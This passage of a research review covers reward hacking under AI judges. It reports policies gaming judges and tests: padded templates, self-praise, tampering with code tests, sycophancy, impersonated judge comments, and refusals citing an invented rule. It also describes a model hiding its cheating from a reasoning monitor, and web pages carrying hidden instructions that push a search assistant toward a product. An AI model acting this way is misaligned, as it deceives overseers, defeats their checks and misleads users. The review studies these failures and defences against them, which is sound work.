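They also varied the size of the bonus. For the rewarded words on medical questions, raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 brought the onset forward from step 133 to step 70. It made less difference to the climb from a 20% share to a 60% share, which took 29 steps with the small bonus and 20 with the large one. The advantage formula suggests why. If clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and don't depend on the feature, a bonus of size *α* gives the trick a lead of

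*α* / √(0.09 + *α*²*x*(1 − *x*)).

At a share of 1%, raising *α* from 0.3 to 1.0 increases the lead from 1.0 to 3.2. At a share of 50%, the same change increases the lead only from 0.9 to 1.7, because the bonus causes much of the spread in scores. A smaller bias in the judge can therefore delay a trick considerably without slowing it much once it has begun to spread.

### Features that accompany good answers

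Wang, Hao and colleagues link the onsets to how often each feature appeared in good responses early on. They took the responses from the first 60 steps and counted those with a clean score above 0.5 as successful. If *p* is the fraction of successful responses that have the feature and *r* is the fraction of unsuccessful ones that do, then

odds ratio = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] / [*r*/(1 − *r*)].

A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in successful and unsuccessful responses. Self-praise has the lowest ratio in the table, 0.53. If it appeared in 10% of unsuccessful responses, it would appear in 5.6% of successful ones.

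Features with low ratios took longer to spread. The researchers' explanation resembles what Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking, except that here the feature also earns its own reward. A friendly closing sentence that often comes with a good medical answer benefits from the answer's clean score as well as the bonus. When self-praise tends to come with poor answers, their low scores offset part of its bonus.

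Hitchhiking is probably too weak to explain the whole delay. Suppose half of responses without the feature succeed, and successful responses score 0.5 higher on average than unsuccessful ones. With an odds ratio of 0.53, about 35% of responses with the feature succeed, so their average clean score is about 0.08 lower and the gain from switching is 0.42. With a ratio of 1.09, the gain is 0.51. This difference should lengthen the wait by about 20%, but on the instruction dataset self-praise took four times as long to appear as the rewarded words.

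Starting frequency is a likelier cause of most of the delay. Under the squared growth law, a trick that starts a quarter as common takes four times as long to spread. Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure accounts for starting frequency, unlike the odds ratio. The odds ratios are also imprecise. Measured over the first 30 steps instead of 60, the ratio for the fixed format is 1.01 instead of 0.86, which would put the format among the features that spread early.

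This can be compared to Batesian mimicry, although the comparison is an inference and does not come from the CHERRL study. A mimic needs a defended species to resemble, and a trick similarly gets a head start if good answers already contain it. But the mimic continues to depend on the defended species because predators keep learning. CHERRL's judge is frozen, so it adds 0.5 for the feature even if no good response contains it any more, and the trick can survive without good answers.

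### What the tricks cost

Wang, Hao and colleagues tested the policies on separate benchmarks, using IFBench for those trained on instructions and HealthBench for those trained on medical questions.

| Policy | Instruction following | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for a warm tone | trick not learned | 43.2 |
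| Bonus for a fixed format | 27.3 | trick not learned |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

All six policies did worse than the one trained without a bonus. On medical questions, the policies that learned the rewarded words or the warm tone improved only slightly, missing most of the gain they would otherwise have made. Both policies that learned self-praise ended well below where they started, even though it was the last trick to spread, so a late onset does not mean that a trick will do little harm.

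These losses are not inevitable, since a response can in principle include a rewarded word without becoming worse. They fit the earlier experiment by Egashira and colleagues, in which a rewarded opening word left the working mostly correct but stopped it from improving further. With a bonus of 0.5, a response can lose almost half of the rubric's total score and still receive a higher total reward.

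### Longer answers and more criteria

CHERRL can't show policies learning to use a trick more heavily within each response, because a response with two instances of self-praise gets the same bonus as a response with one. Ordinary rubrics do reward heavier use, because they contain many criteria and each additional fact, warning or heading may satisfy another one.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B policy on medical and science questions, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as satisfied and calculated the fraction, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

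With the weak judge, this fraction rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, then stayed high. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. On medical questions, 14B and 32B policies trained against the weak judge showed almost the same increase as the 7B policy.

The kinds of mistake hardly changed during training. In about a third of the 53,447 cases, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a multi-part criterion. In another third, it gave credit for something the response had only implied, and in most of the rest it accepted a related point in place of the required one. Some of Lyu and colleagues' policies had moved on to a stronger kind of trick, but this policy just produced more of the same errors.

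Responses to medical questions also grew longer, to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one. The rubrics favored longer responses, since about 90% of the weight was for including something and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. In the medical run with the strong judge, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 28% to 43%, while its performance on the other criteria fell slightly.

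Some of the added length was useful. When the panel rated the same policy's responses from 1 to 7 without a rubric, completeness improved by 1.1 points, but accuracy fell by 0.9, conciseness by 2.9 and overall quality by 1.0. The evidence that the rubric caused the padding is correlational, because the researchers didn't train with a rubric that penalized faults more heavily. Responses to a given prompt tended to be longest at the points in training when they satisfied the most criteria for including something.

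A policy can use a trick more and more heavily until something other than the judge, such as a length limit, stops it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as an independent "gold" judge. Late in training, the 8B policy's responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science response ran up to the length limit. On science questions, its gold score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

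### Changing which criteria count

Yang and colleagues tried to make such templates less rewarding without changing the judge. At each step, they ignored a random 30% to 50% of each prompt's criteria, and ignored the same ones for every response in a group. A template that satisfies one criterion then gets no reward in steps where that criterion is ignored.

The template still raises the reward on average. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, every response's lead over its group halves on average, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels that common factor. The lead does become more variable, especially when it comes from a single criterion. Suppose one response beats its group by 10 points on one criterion and another beats it by 1 point on each of ten. Both then lead by 5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first lead and only about 1.6 for the second.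 Noisier rewards may slow the learning of narrow tricks, although Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

The results suggest that leaving out some criteria slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On science questions, the 8B policy's gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half of the criteria were left out, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric. Its score on the full rubric during training was about the same. Leaving out similar criteria together worked better, because otherwise a near-copy of an omitted criterion could keep rewarding the same template. Leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

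### A trick that also fooled the gold judge

In the runs Yang and colleagues describe, the gold judge's score fell as the policy got worse. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a gold judge's score can also rise because of a trick.

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters, which scored each response from 0 to 9. Smaller judges were trained on its scores. Non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly, while reasoning judges also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. Each small judge then stayed frozen while policies trained against it for up to 1,200 steps.

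Almost all the policies eventually earned close to the maximum score from their own judge. The gold judge's scores depended on how the researchers had trained the small judge. (Agreement with the gold judge is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.)

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell |
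| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | fell |
| 8B, reasoned without imitating the gold judge | 86.0 | fell |
| 4B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | rose |
| 8B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | rose |

How often a judge agreed with the gold judge on ordinary responses did not predict how well the policies trained with it would do. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less often than the 14B non-reasoning judge did, yet only the policies trained with the 4B judge kept improving under the gold judge. With larger non-reasoning judges, the policies' gold-judge scores peaked higher and declined later, but they still declined. A KL penalty did not prevent the decline either. Judges that had learned from shorter reasoning produced weaker policies.

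The successful policies' gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from one of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same deceptive format in all of them. Each response refused the request by citing an invented rule, pretended to end, and then praised the refusal as correct. Anyone watching only the gold score would have mistaken this for a breakthrough. The judge's instructions already included defences against such tricks. The researchers added rules aimed at this format, but the gold judge still gave it high scores.

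This weakens a common way of checking for reward hacking. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge couldn't make its score fall while the training judge's score rises, so a growing gap between the two is a sign of hacking. A fall in the gold score is good evidence of hacking if the gold judge's errors don't change along with the policy. But a missing gap is not evidence of quality, because the policy may have found a trick that fools both judges.

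### After the trick has taken over

When a frozen judge scores each response separately, it is easy to estimate how much a policy still gains from using a trick once all responses use it. The judge has not changed, so an honest response from the start of training would get about the same score at the end. The policy's final score minus its starting score is therefore roughly what it would lose by going back to its original behaviour. In Liu and colleagues' runs, scores were near the maximum even though all the inspected responses used the trick, so the trick still gave an advantage.

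Mathematics problems allow a cleaner estimate, because researchers can check whether accuracy improved. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied self-play training with judges that see no reference answer. After one round, a frozen judge accepted 93% of an 8B policy's wrong answers, up from 44%, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. In a five-round run with a 4B policy, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed roughly flat.

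Where the payoff settles depends on the judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the same small policy trained against three judges of similar size from different developers. By steps 101 to 150, the share of the policy's wrong answers that the judge accepted had risen from 16% to 47% with a Qwen judge, from 28% to 76% with a Llama judge, and from 27% to 89% with an OLMo judge. The policy's success levelled off with all three, but the judges did not go back to rejecting the answers as they became common.

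### Which other judges a trick can fool

Most of the tricks in these runs worked less well on judges the policy had not trained against. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel rejected most of the new credit that the weak judge gave late in training, and the gold scores fell in most of the other experiments. But tricks can also transfer, as Liu and colleagues found when they tested their Llama-based policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different instructions, on which GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a fixed opponent. Its win rate was 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts and 89.6% in creative writing, where Gemini 2.5 had 85.2%.

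The trick may have fooled both judges because the small judge had learned to imitate the gold judge. A judge that learns to reason like another model could also learn to make the same mistakes, and policies trained with reasoning judges that had not imitated the gold judge found no trick that kept fooling the gold judge. Alternatively, weaker judges may have flaws that are easier to exploit and that stronger judges don't share. A policy would find those flaws first, so it would learn a trick that also fools a stronger model only if its own judge lacked them. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

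Neither explanation fully accounts for the GPT-4.1 result, since Liu and colleagues had not used that model to train anything. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses, so this result alone doesn't show that the trick would fool unrelated judges. Policies that started from two Qwen models also did worse on the benchmark. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports a blind spot shared by judges of different families and sizes, but on mathematics problems.

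A trick that exploits the rubric can carry over to a new judge more easily, because it doesn't depend on a judge making a mistake. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's responses to the original model's on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's on 78%. A developer who replaced the judge but kept the rubric would therefore keep rewarding the long, less accurate answers.

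## Judges that are retrained or given an opponent

Almost all the judges in the last two sections were frozen. Developers can instead retrain the judge while the policy trains, so that the judge keeps learning, as predators do. They can also keep the judge frozen and train a second model to point out the policy's mistakes.

### How fast the judge has to respond

A toy calculation shows what retraining could achieve. Suppose that each retraining lowers the trick's acceptance rate in proportion to the trick's share *x* at that moment:

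acceptance rate of the trick = 0.9 − *kx*.

The number *k* describes how strongly the judge responds. If the judge always accepts 20% of honest attempts, the gain from switching to the trick is 0.7 − *kx*.

With a *k* of 0.5, the judge still accepts the trick 40% of the time when its share reaches 100%, twice as often as honest attempts, so the trick takes over however often the developer retrains the judge. With a *k* of 0.9, the trick's gain over honest attempts falls to zero when its share reaches 78%. Above that share the trick does worse than honest attempts, so a mixture of the two can be stable.

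The stable mixture is a poor result for the developer. The judge accepts 20% of all responses there, as it did before the policy discovered the trick, but only 22% of responses are still honest attempts. The balance improves if the policy gets better at the task. If the judge came to accept half of honest attempts, the trick's share would settle at 44% instead of 78%.

Whether the policy reaches this balance depends on how often the developer retrains the judge. The judge is frozen between retrainings, and the trick spreads or declines according to its last measured share. The table assumes the ordinary replicator equation, a *k* of 0.9 and a starting share of 1%. A gain of 0.7 multiplies the odds of using the trick by 1.01 per step, and smaller gains have proportionally smaller effects.

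| Steps between retrainings | Share of the trick at successive retrainings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 16%, 67%, 75%, 77%, 78% | Stable mixture |
| 1,100 | 99.8%, 96%, 64%, 92%, 61%, 94% | Lasting cycle between 62% and 94% |
| 2,500 | Almost exactly 100% | Honest attempts disappear |

In this example, cycles persist if the interval is longer than about 900 steps. The judge then reacts to a share that is long out of date, so each correction overshoots.

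In the last row, fewer than one response in 400 million is an honest attempt by the time of the first retraining. The new judge rejects the trick every time, but at 256 responses per step, the policy would write only 640,000 responses before the next retraining, so it would almost certainly produce no honest attempt for training to reinforce. Under the squared law for group-relative training, honest attempts disappear much more slowly near fixation, which gives the developer more time.

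The formula also assumes that the judge forgets, so its acceptance rate for the trick rises again when the trick becomes rare, as happens with predators that stop meeting a pattern. A judge that remembered every correction could eliminate the trick. The formula also includes only one trick, but in the runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked a trick, another replaced it.

### Correcting the judge with known answers

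*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model at every training step, the shortest possible interval. The policy writes 16 responses to a mathematics problem, and a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters scores them against the reference answer. After the usual group-relative calculation, the program builds a pair of examples for the reward model. The good example is one of the policy's responses that a rule-based checker marked correct. For the bad example, an assistant model rewrites the good one to end in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms the error. The reward model then learns to score the two further apart.

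The checker rejects many correct answers but rarely approves a wrong one, so its approvals make reliable examples. In a separate test, 345 of the 360 answers it approved were correct, and it rejected 204 other correct answers.

Hong and colleagues trained two small policies on 10,000 problems and compared their average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Qwen policy, 1.5B | Llama policy, 1B |
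|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper gives 38.9% for the Qwen policy with the frozen reward model, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%.)

With the frozen reward model, the Qwen policy's training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 at around step 120 while its test accuracy collapsed. With the updated reward model, the reward stayed near 0.5 and no trick took over, but it's unclear why. The bad examples used for the updates were altered versions of good answers, not the policy's own attempts to exploit the reward model, so the trick itself may never have been labelled as wrong. Frequent updates may keep changing which odd responses score highly, so that none is rewarded for long enough to spread. The updates did not make the reward model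 noticeably better at judging ordinary answers, since its accuracy on a fixed test stayed at about 89.7% throughout.

The method also needs a reference answer and a working checker for every update. A developer who has both could use the checker as the reward, which did almost as well. The difference was half a percentage point, too small to support much of a conclusion. *Cooper* is therefore better evidence that updating the judge can prevent a collapse than that updating is necessary when answers can be checked.

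When labels cover only a small part of what the policy writes, a correction may not carry over to the rest. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge whose developers adjusted its prompt on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, the judge agreed with human labels only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

### Searching for tricks before the policy finds them

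In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model called the Hacker to find flaws in a frozen reward model, and another called the Auditor to detect responses that exploit them. The Hacker earns reward for responses that score highly and escape detection. The Auditor is a small network that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a response is genuine.

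The Auditor's genuine examples are responses that people preferred, which the researchers also checked against a ground-truth measure for each task. Its bad examples are responses from the Hacker that score higher than the preferred response but whose activations differ from a rejected response's in an unusual direction. The preferred response's activations don't differ from the rejected one's in that way. The researchers used these differences to identify exploits, so they didn't have to label them by hand.

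After this contest, they froze the Auditor and trained a new policy. They multiplied each response's reward by the Auditor's estimated probability that the response was genuine, raised to a power of 2 or 3. With a power of 2, a response with an estimated probability of 89% keeps 79% of its reward, and one with 21% keeps 4%.

The table shows results for a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters. "Code gaming" means writing the expected outputs into a program or tampering with its tests, and "sycophancy" means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

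| Training | Code gaming | Programs passing hidden tests | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% | 34.1% |
| Frozen reward model | 56.9% | 37.1% | 67.6% |
| Reward model retrained once on the Hacker's responses | 32.3% | 36.8% | 43.1% |
| Frozen reward model with the Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% | 36.4% |

The Auditor almost eliminated the increase in sycophancy, but code gaming continued at nearly five times its original rate. The measurements count only known tricks, so they can't rule out new ones, though the policy still passed more hidden tests. The Auditor had also stopped learning by the time it faced the final policy. With a longer run, the policy might have found a way around it, as policies do with other frozen judges.

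The contest between the Hacker and the Auditor is closer to the toy calculation. Beigi and colleagues varied the number of Hacker updates per Auditor update and measured code gaming in the final policy. It was lowest, at 18.4%, with five Hacker updates per Auditor update. It rose to 22.2% with ten, as expected if the Auditor lagged behind, but also to 24.1% with three. An Auditor that improves too quickly gives the Hacker little useful feedback, so the Hacker finds fewer tricks for the Auditor to learn from. The toy calculation leaves this out because it assumes the judge always has examples of the trick.

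The Auditor also kept training on past exploits that it had failed to detect, and storing more of them helped. The final policy gamed 25.0% of programs when the Auditor had room for 250 exploits, and 18.4% when it had room for 1,000. The researchers also trained the Hacker against a slowly changing average of past Auditors, to prevent the two from repeating the same cycle of adapting to each other.

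Training the Auditor on one trick gave only partial protection against another. An Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code gaming reduced it to 19.6%. The Hacker's behavior transferred easily from one trick to another. Training it only to game code raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%.

A policy can also respond to detection by hiding the trick. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and others in which a monitor read a coding model's written reasoning and caught it cheating. Once the monitor's findings affected the reward, the model kept cheating but learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning, which made the monitor less effective than when it had no influence on training.

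### Repairing a rubric during training

Writing and roleplay have no answer key, so a developer needs another source of corrections. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a more capable model for this. Every five training steps, GPT-5.4 examined the policy's recent responses and their scores, then proposed changes to the criteria, to how the judge scored them, or to how the program combined the scores. The program tested each proposal on the same responses and adopted the best one, or kept the current system if none was better. The judge was a frozen model with 27 billion parameters.

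A separate audit, whose categories GPT-5.4 never saw, measured how often the trained policies used known tricks.

| Reward system | Tricks in writing | Tricks in roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Fixed rubric | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| Revised every five steps | 6.5% | 5.3% |
| Final revised system, used unchanged from the start | 5.4% | 7.2% |

In writing, one family of tricks persisted through repeated revisions. The policy had learned to produce template-like text with unfilled placeholders, word-count labels and padding. GPT-5.4 added a penalty for such text at step 15 and adjusted it at step 20. Long templates were still often escaping the penalty by step 35, so GPT-5.4 tightened the rule against padding. It made another change for placeholders and word-count labels at step 40 and added a special rule for placeholders in brackets at step 55. The program rejected one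 proposal at step 50 because it made the scores of different responses too similar, and another at step 60 because it penalized plain or technical writing that was not a template. GPT-5.4 was still adjusting the penalty for placeholders and word-count labels between steps 95 and 115.

The old trick therefore became rarer but didn't die out, and it was replaced mostly by a variant that the latest rule had missed. This resembles the stable mixture in the toy calculation more than extinction, although the policy's share was far below 78%.

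The last row of the table gives mixed support for continual revision. Li and colleagues conclude that even a comprehensive reward system can't stay reliable if it is fixed. The roleplay results support this, since using the final system from the start allowed more tricks than continual revision did, and quality was about five points lower on a 100-point scale. For writing, the fixed final system allowed slightly fewer tricks, and quality was only 0.7 points lower. Much of the benefit of revision for writing may have come from finding a better rubric, which a developer could then reuse.

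The outside information used in the revisions came from GPT-5.4's judgment, not from ground-truth labels, so a trick that also fooled GPT-5.4 would have gone uncorrected.

### A frozen judge with a trained critic

A judge's verdicts can adapt to the policy even if the judge never changes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by adding an opponent that argues against each answer, a method called debate. The policy was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

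The policy solves a mathematics problem as "Alice" and writes a short critique of Alice's solution as "Bob". The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. Training improves both roles together, using the same weights. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

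In the baseline runs without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments falsely attributed to the judge or a critic. About 90% of answers contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60% mark. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and rewards rose while accuracy fell.

With Bob present, the impersonation was absent late in training, although Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a policy rewarded with the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. The judge's verdicts also stayed accurate for longer, and Alice's accuracy did not fall after its peak as it had in the baseline. This stability may matter more than the two extra points, because a developer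 without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

Some of this stability may have come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. Slower training alone would delay a trick. But in preliminary tests, a critic that did not learn brought no improvement over the baseline, which suggests that Bob's adaptation did much of the work. (Another alternative, having the judge choose between two solutions, led to faster hacking than the baseline.)

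Bob adapts in the same training steps as Alice, so the delay that causes cycles in the toy calculation is very short. The researchers looked for cycles by pairing each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Both roles improved at first, then levelled off about 40% of the way through training, with no clear sign of cycling. The comparison paired only versions separated by about 5% of the training run, so it could have missed a slow cycle.

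The critic can exploit the judge too. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers think a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and others in which the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections, even as the solver's accuracy rose.

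Telling Bob to be honest made no difference. One version of the instructions asked Bob to confirm correct solutions, but Bob got no reward for this and rarely did it by late training. If a critic persuades the judge to reject honest attempts and the trick equally often, the trick keeps its advantage. Bob helps only to the extent that the judge finds valid objections more convincing than invented ones.

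A weaker judge found it harder to tell them apart. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited it to 50 words, Bob began to bluff, invent quotations from Alice's solution and put claims in capital letters, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply restored accuracy almost to the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge, although her replies were also full of bold text and accusations. In a separate test, Bob became fairly good at recognizing wrong answers but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth, which limits how much any critic can contribute.

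### Judges that learn from their own policy

Retraining can also make a trick more rewarding as it spreads. If a judge learns from the policy's responses without independent labels, it may come to treat whatever is common as good. Suppose the judge accepts a trick 15% of the time when it is rare and 45% of the time when every response uses it, with a steady rise in between, and always accepts honest attempts 20% of the time. The trick then does worse than honest attempts until about 17% of responses use it, and better after that.

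In the simplest case, majority voting, some developers without reference answers let the policy answer a question several times and reward the most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that training on this reward makes the policy converge on the answer it was already most likely to give, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the policy gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. In groups of eight, the wrong answer is the most common in 59% of groups and the right one in 17%, with ties in the rest. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more common. If the starting shares were reversed, the same rule would lead to the right answer.

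Language models that judge their own work are less predictable. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* used Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge for grade-school mathematics. In three of five runs, the judge's approval rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no significant change in accuracy, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. The other two runs showed no significant inflation.

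The same answers also fooled a Qwen judge, so sharing a model was not the whole cause. That judge accepted 35% of wrong answers before training and more than 60% after. When it had to solve each problem before seeing the policy's answer, it accepted only about 1% or less of the same wrong answers, so the weakness came from reading a persuasive solution first. This remedy only works on problems the judge can solve, which excludes many of the cases where developers most want help.

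A few known answers may be enough to prevent a collapse. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy earned reward when an evaluator answered questions about its solutions favourably, such as whether they were correct. In long runs of self-evaluation, accuracy eventually fell sharply while the reward kept rising, and the written reasoning became formulaic. Showing the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of prompts prevented the collapse, and so did 1%. Egashira and colleagues needed far more ground truth to prevent a collapse in their arithmetic runs, so 1% will not always be enough.

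Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from other systems. They cite work on URPO, a combined policy and judge, in which rewards generated entirely by the model often failed to produce a reliable judge without human preference data. They also cite a study by Wolf and others in which repeatedly refreshing the reward model reduced reward hacking, but only with certain ways of updating it and carrying over old data.

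*Cooper* shows that training a judge on its own policy's responses is not always dangerous. Its reward model was trained on those responses at every step and did not drift towards approving everything, because the checker determined which ones could serve as good examples. A judge that took the policy's highest-scoring responses as its good examples would lack this protection, since those responses would include any successful trick.

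## Contests in which answers are compared with each other

Most of the judges described so far scored each answer on its own. Others pick a winner. For example, a shopping assistant recommends one of several products, and in some benchmarks a model picks the better of two answers. One competitor's gain is another's loss. As a trick spreads, its users can end up winning no more often than before anyone used it, but any one of them who stopped using it would win less often.

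### The win rate at each share

Suppose each competitor faces a randomly chosen rival and the judge has to choose one of the two answers. The trick beats an honest attempt with probability *w*. When both answers use the trick, or neither does, each wins half the time. If *x* is the trick's share among the rivals, the win rates are

trick: *x*/2 + (1 − *x*)*w*

honest attempt: *x*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *x*)/2

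When we subtract the second from the first, every term containing *x* cancels:

gain from switching = *w* − 1/2.

The table shows the win rates for *w* = 0.8.

| Share of the trick | Win rate with the trick | Win rate of an honest attempt | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| 25% | 72.5% | 42.5% | 30 points |
| 50% | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| 75% | 57.5% | 27.5% | 30 points |
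| Almost 100% | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

Early adopters of the trick win 80% of their contests, and their extra wins all come from honest rivals. Once every policy has adopted the trick, no honest rivals remain, and each policy wins 50%, as it did before the trick existed. A policy that doesn't use the trick when all the others do wins only 20%.

This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all are worse off if everyone defects than if nobody does. The contest in the table meets only the first condition, because competitors win as often when all of them use the trick as when none do. It would meet both if using the trick also had a drawback. If the drawback were as bad as losing 5 points of win rate, adopting the trick would still bring a net gain of 25 points whatever share of competitors used it, but if all of them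 used it, each would end up with the equivalent of a 45% win rate instead of 50%. All the competitors would then benefit from a ban that everyone obeyed, but each would gain by breaking it. The trick may also harm people outside the contest, such as users who get worse answers.

When the judge picks one winner from a larger field, the gain from adopting the trick depends on how many others have adopted it. Suppose there are ten competitors, and the judge is four times as likely to pick an answer with the trick as an honest one (which again makes *w* 0.8 in a contest of two). The first adopter raises its chance of winning from 10% to 31%, a gain of 21 points. The last abstainer can raise its chance from 2.7% to 10%, a gain of 7 points. Adopting the trick still improves a competitor's chance however many others have adopted it, and the last abstainer's chance grows by a larger factor than the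 first adopter's did.

Both calculations assume that the judge's preference for the trick does not depend on how many answers use it. That may be wrong even for a frozen judge. Unlike a judge that scores answers separately, one that reads several side by side can detect that they all make the same claim.

### Rewriting documents for a model that ranks them

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured how a trick's benefit changes with the number of adopters. It studied conversational search engines, in which a language model reads the documents a search has found and writes an answer citing them. Website owners and sellers want the model to cite them early, much as they want to rank high in ordinary search results.

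The benchmark has more than 1,900 queries in six domains: retail products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. For a typical product query, the model received ten product descriptions and recommended five. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite descriptions to appeal to the model, for instance by adding statistics or quotations, making the tone more authoritative, or putting a summary for language models at the top. They then counted how many places the rewritten document moved up in the order of the model's citations. The product itself stayed the same, although a clearer description could also help a buyer.

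Rewriting a single document achieved little. The largest average gain was 0.36 places, from adding the summary to retail products. Of the documents with this summary, 26% moved up, 13% moved down and 61% did not move. Only three average gains were statistically significant, all for products. On a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, no average gain was significant, and almost every kind of rewriting made the average rank of products worse. By comparison, moving a retail description to the top of the list given to GPT-4o-mini improved its rank by 2.77 places.

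The researchers raised the number of rewritten documents from one to ten for the two best methods. As they did, the average gain per adopter fell steadily towards zero, and they concluded that early adopters lose their advantage as others follow.

If all ten documents had been rewritten, their average gain would have been zero however well the rewriting worked, because the average of ranks 1 to 10 is always 5.5. Suppose the summary raises a document's chance of ranking ahead of any given unmodified rival from 50% to 54%. If only one document has the summary, it has nine such rivals and would gain an average of 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 places, which matches the best measured result.

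| Adopters, out of 10 | Average change for an adopter | Average change for an abstainer | Gain if one abstainer adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.36 | −0.04 | 0.36 |
| 5 | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.36 |
| 9 | +0.04 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0 | no abstainers | no abstainers |

The adopters' gain falls in a straight line to zero, although the summary works equally well throughout. We would therefore expect the measured decline even if the trick kept working. A trick that weakened would also produce a decline, and we can't distinguish the two cases from this experiment because Puerto and colleagues calculated only the gains for the rewritten documents, not the losses for the others.

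*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of this field, recommends testing several levels of adoption, for example 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and estimating the effect on both treated and untreated documents. It also warns that tests with a single adopter can't predict what will happen once a method is widespread.

### When every competitor can lose

A ranking has a fixed number of places, but a search assistant can recommend several products or none, so the competitors can lose as a group. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) found this in an adversarial version of the contest, where web pages contained text aimed at the model instead of the reader, such as hidden instructions to favour a product.

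These attacks were much more effective than the rewriting in *C-SEO Bench*. When the researchers asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose among invented and real cameras, it recommended the invented ones 34% of the time without an attack and 59% with one. The real cameras, from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, reached 58%.

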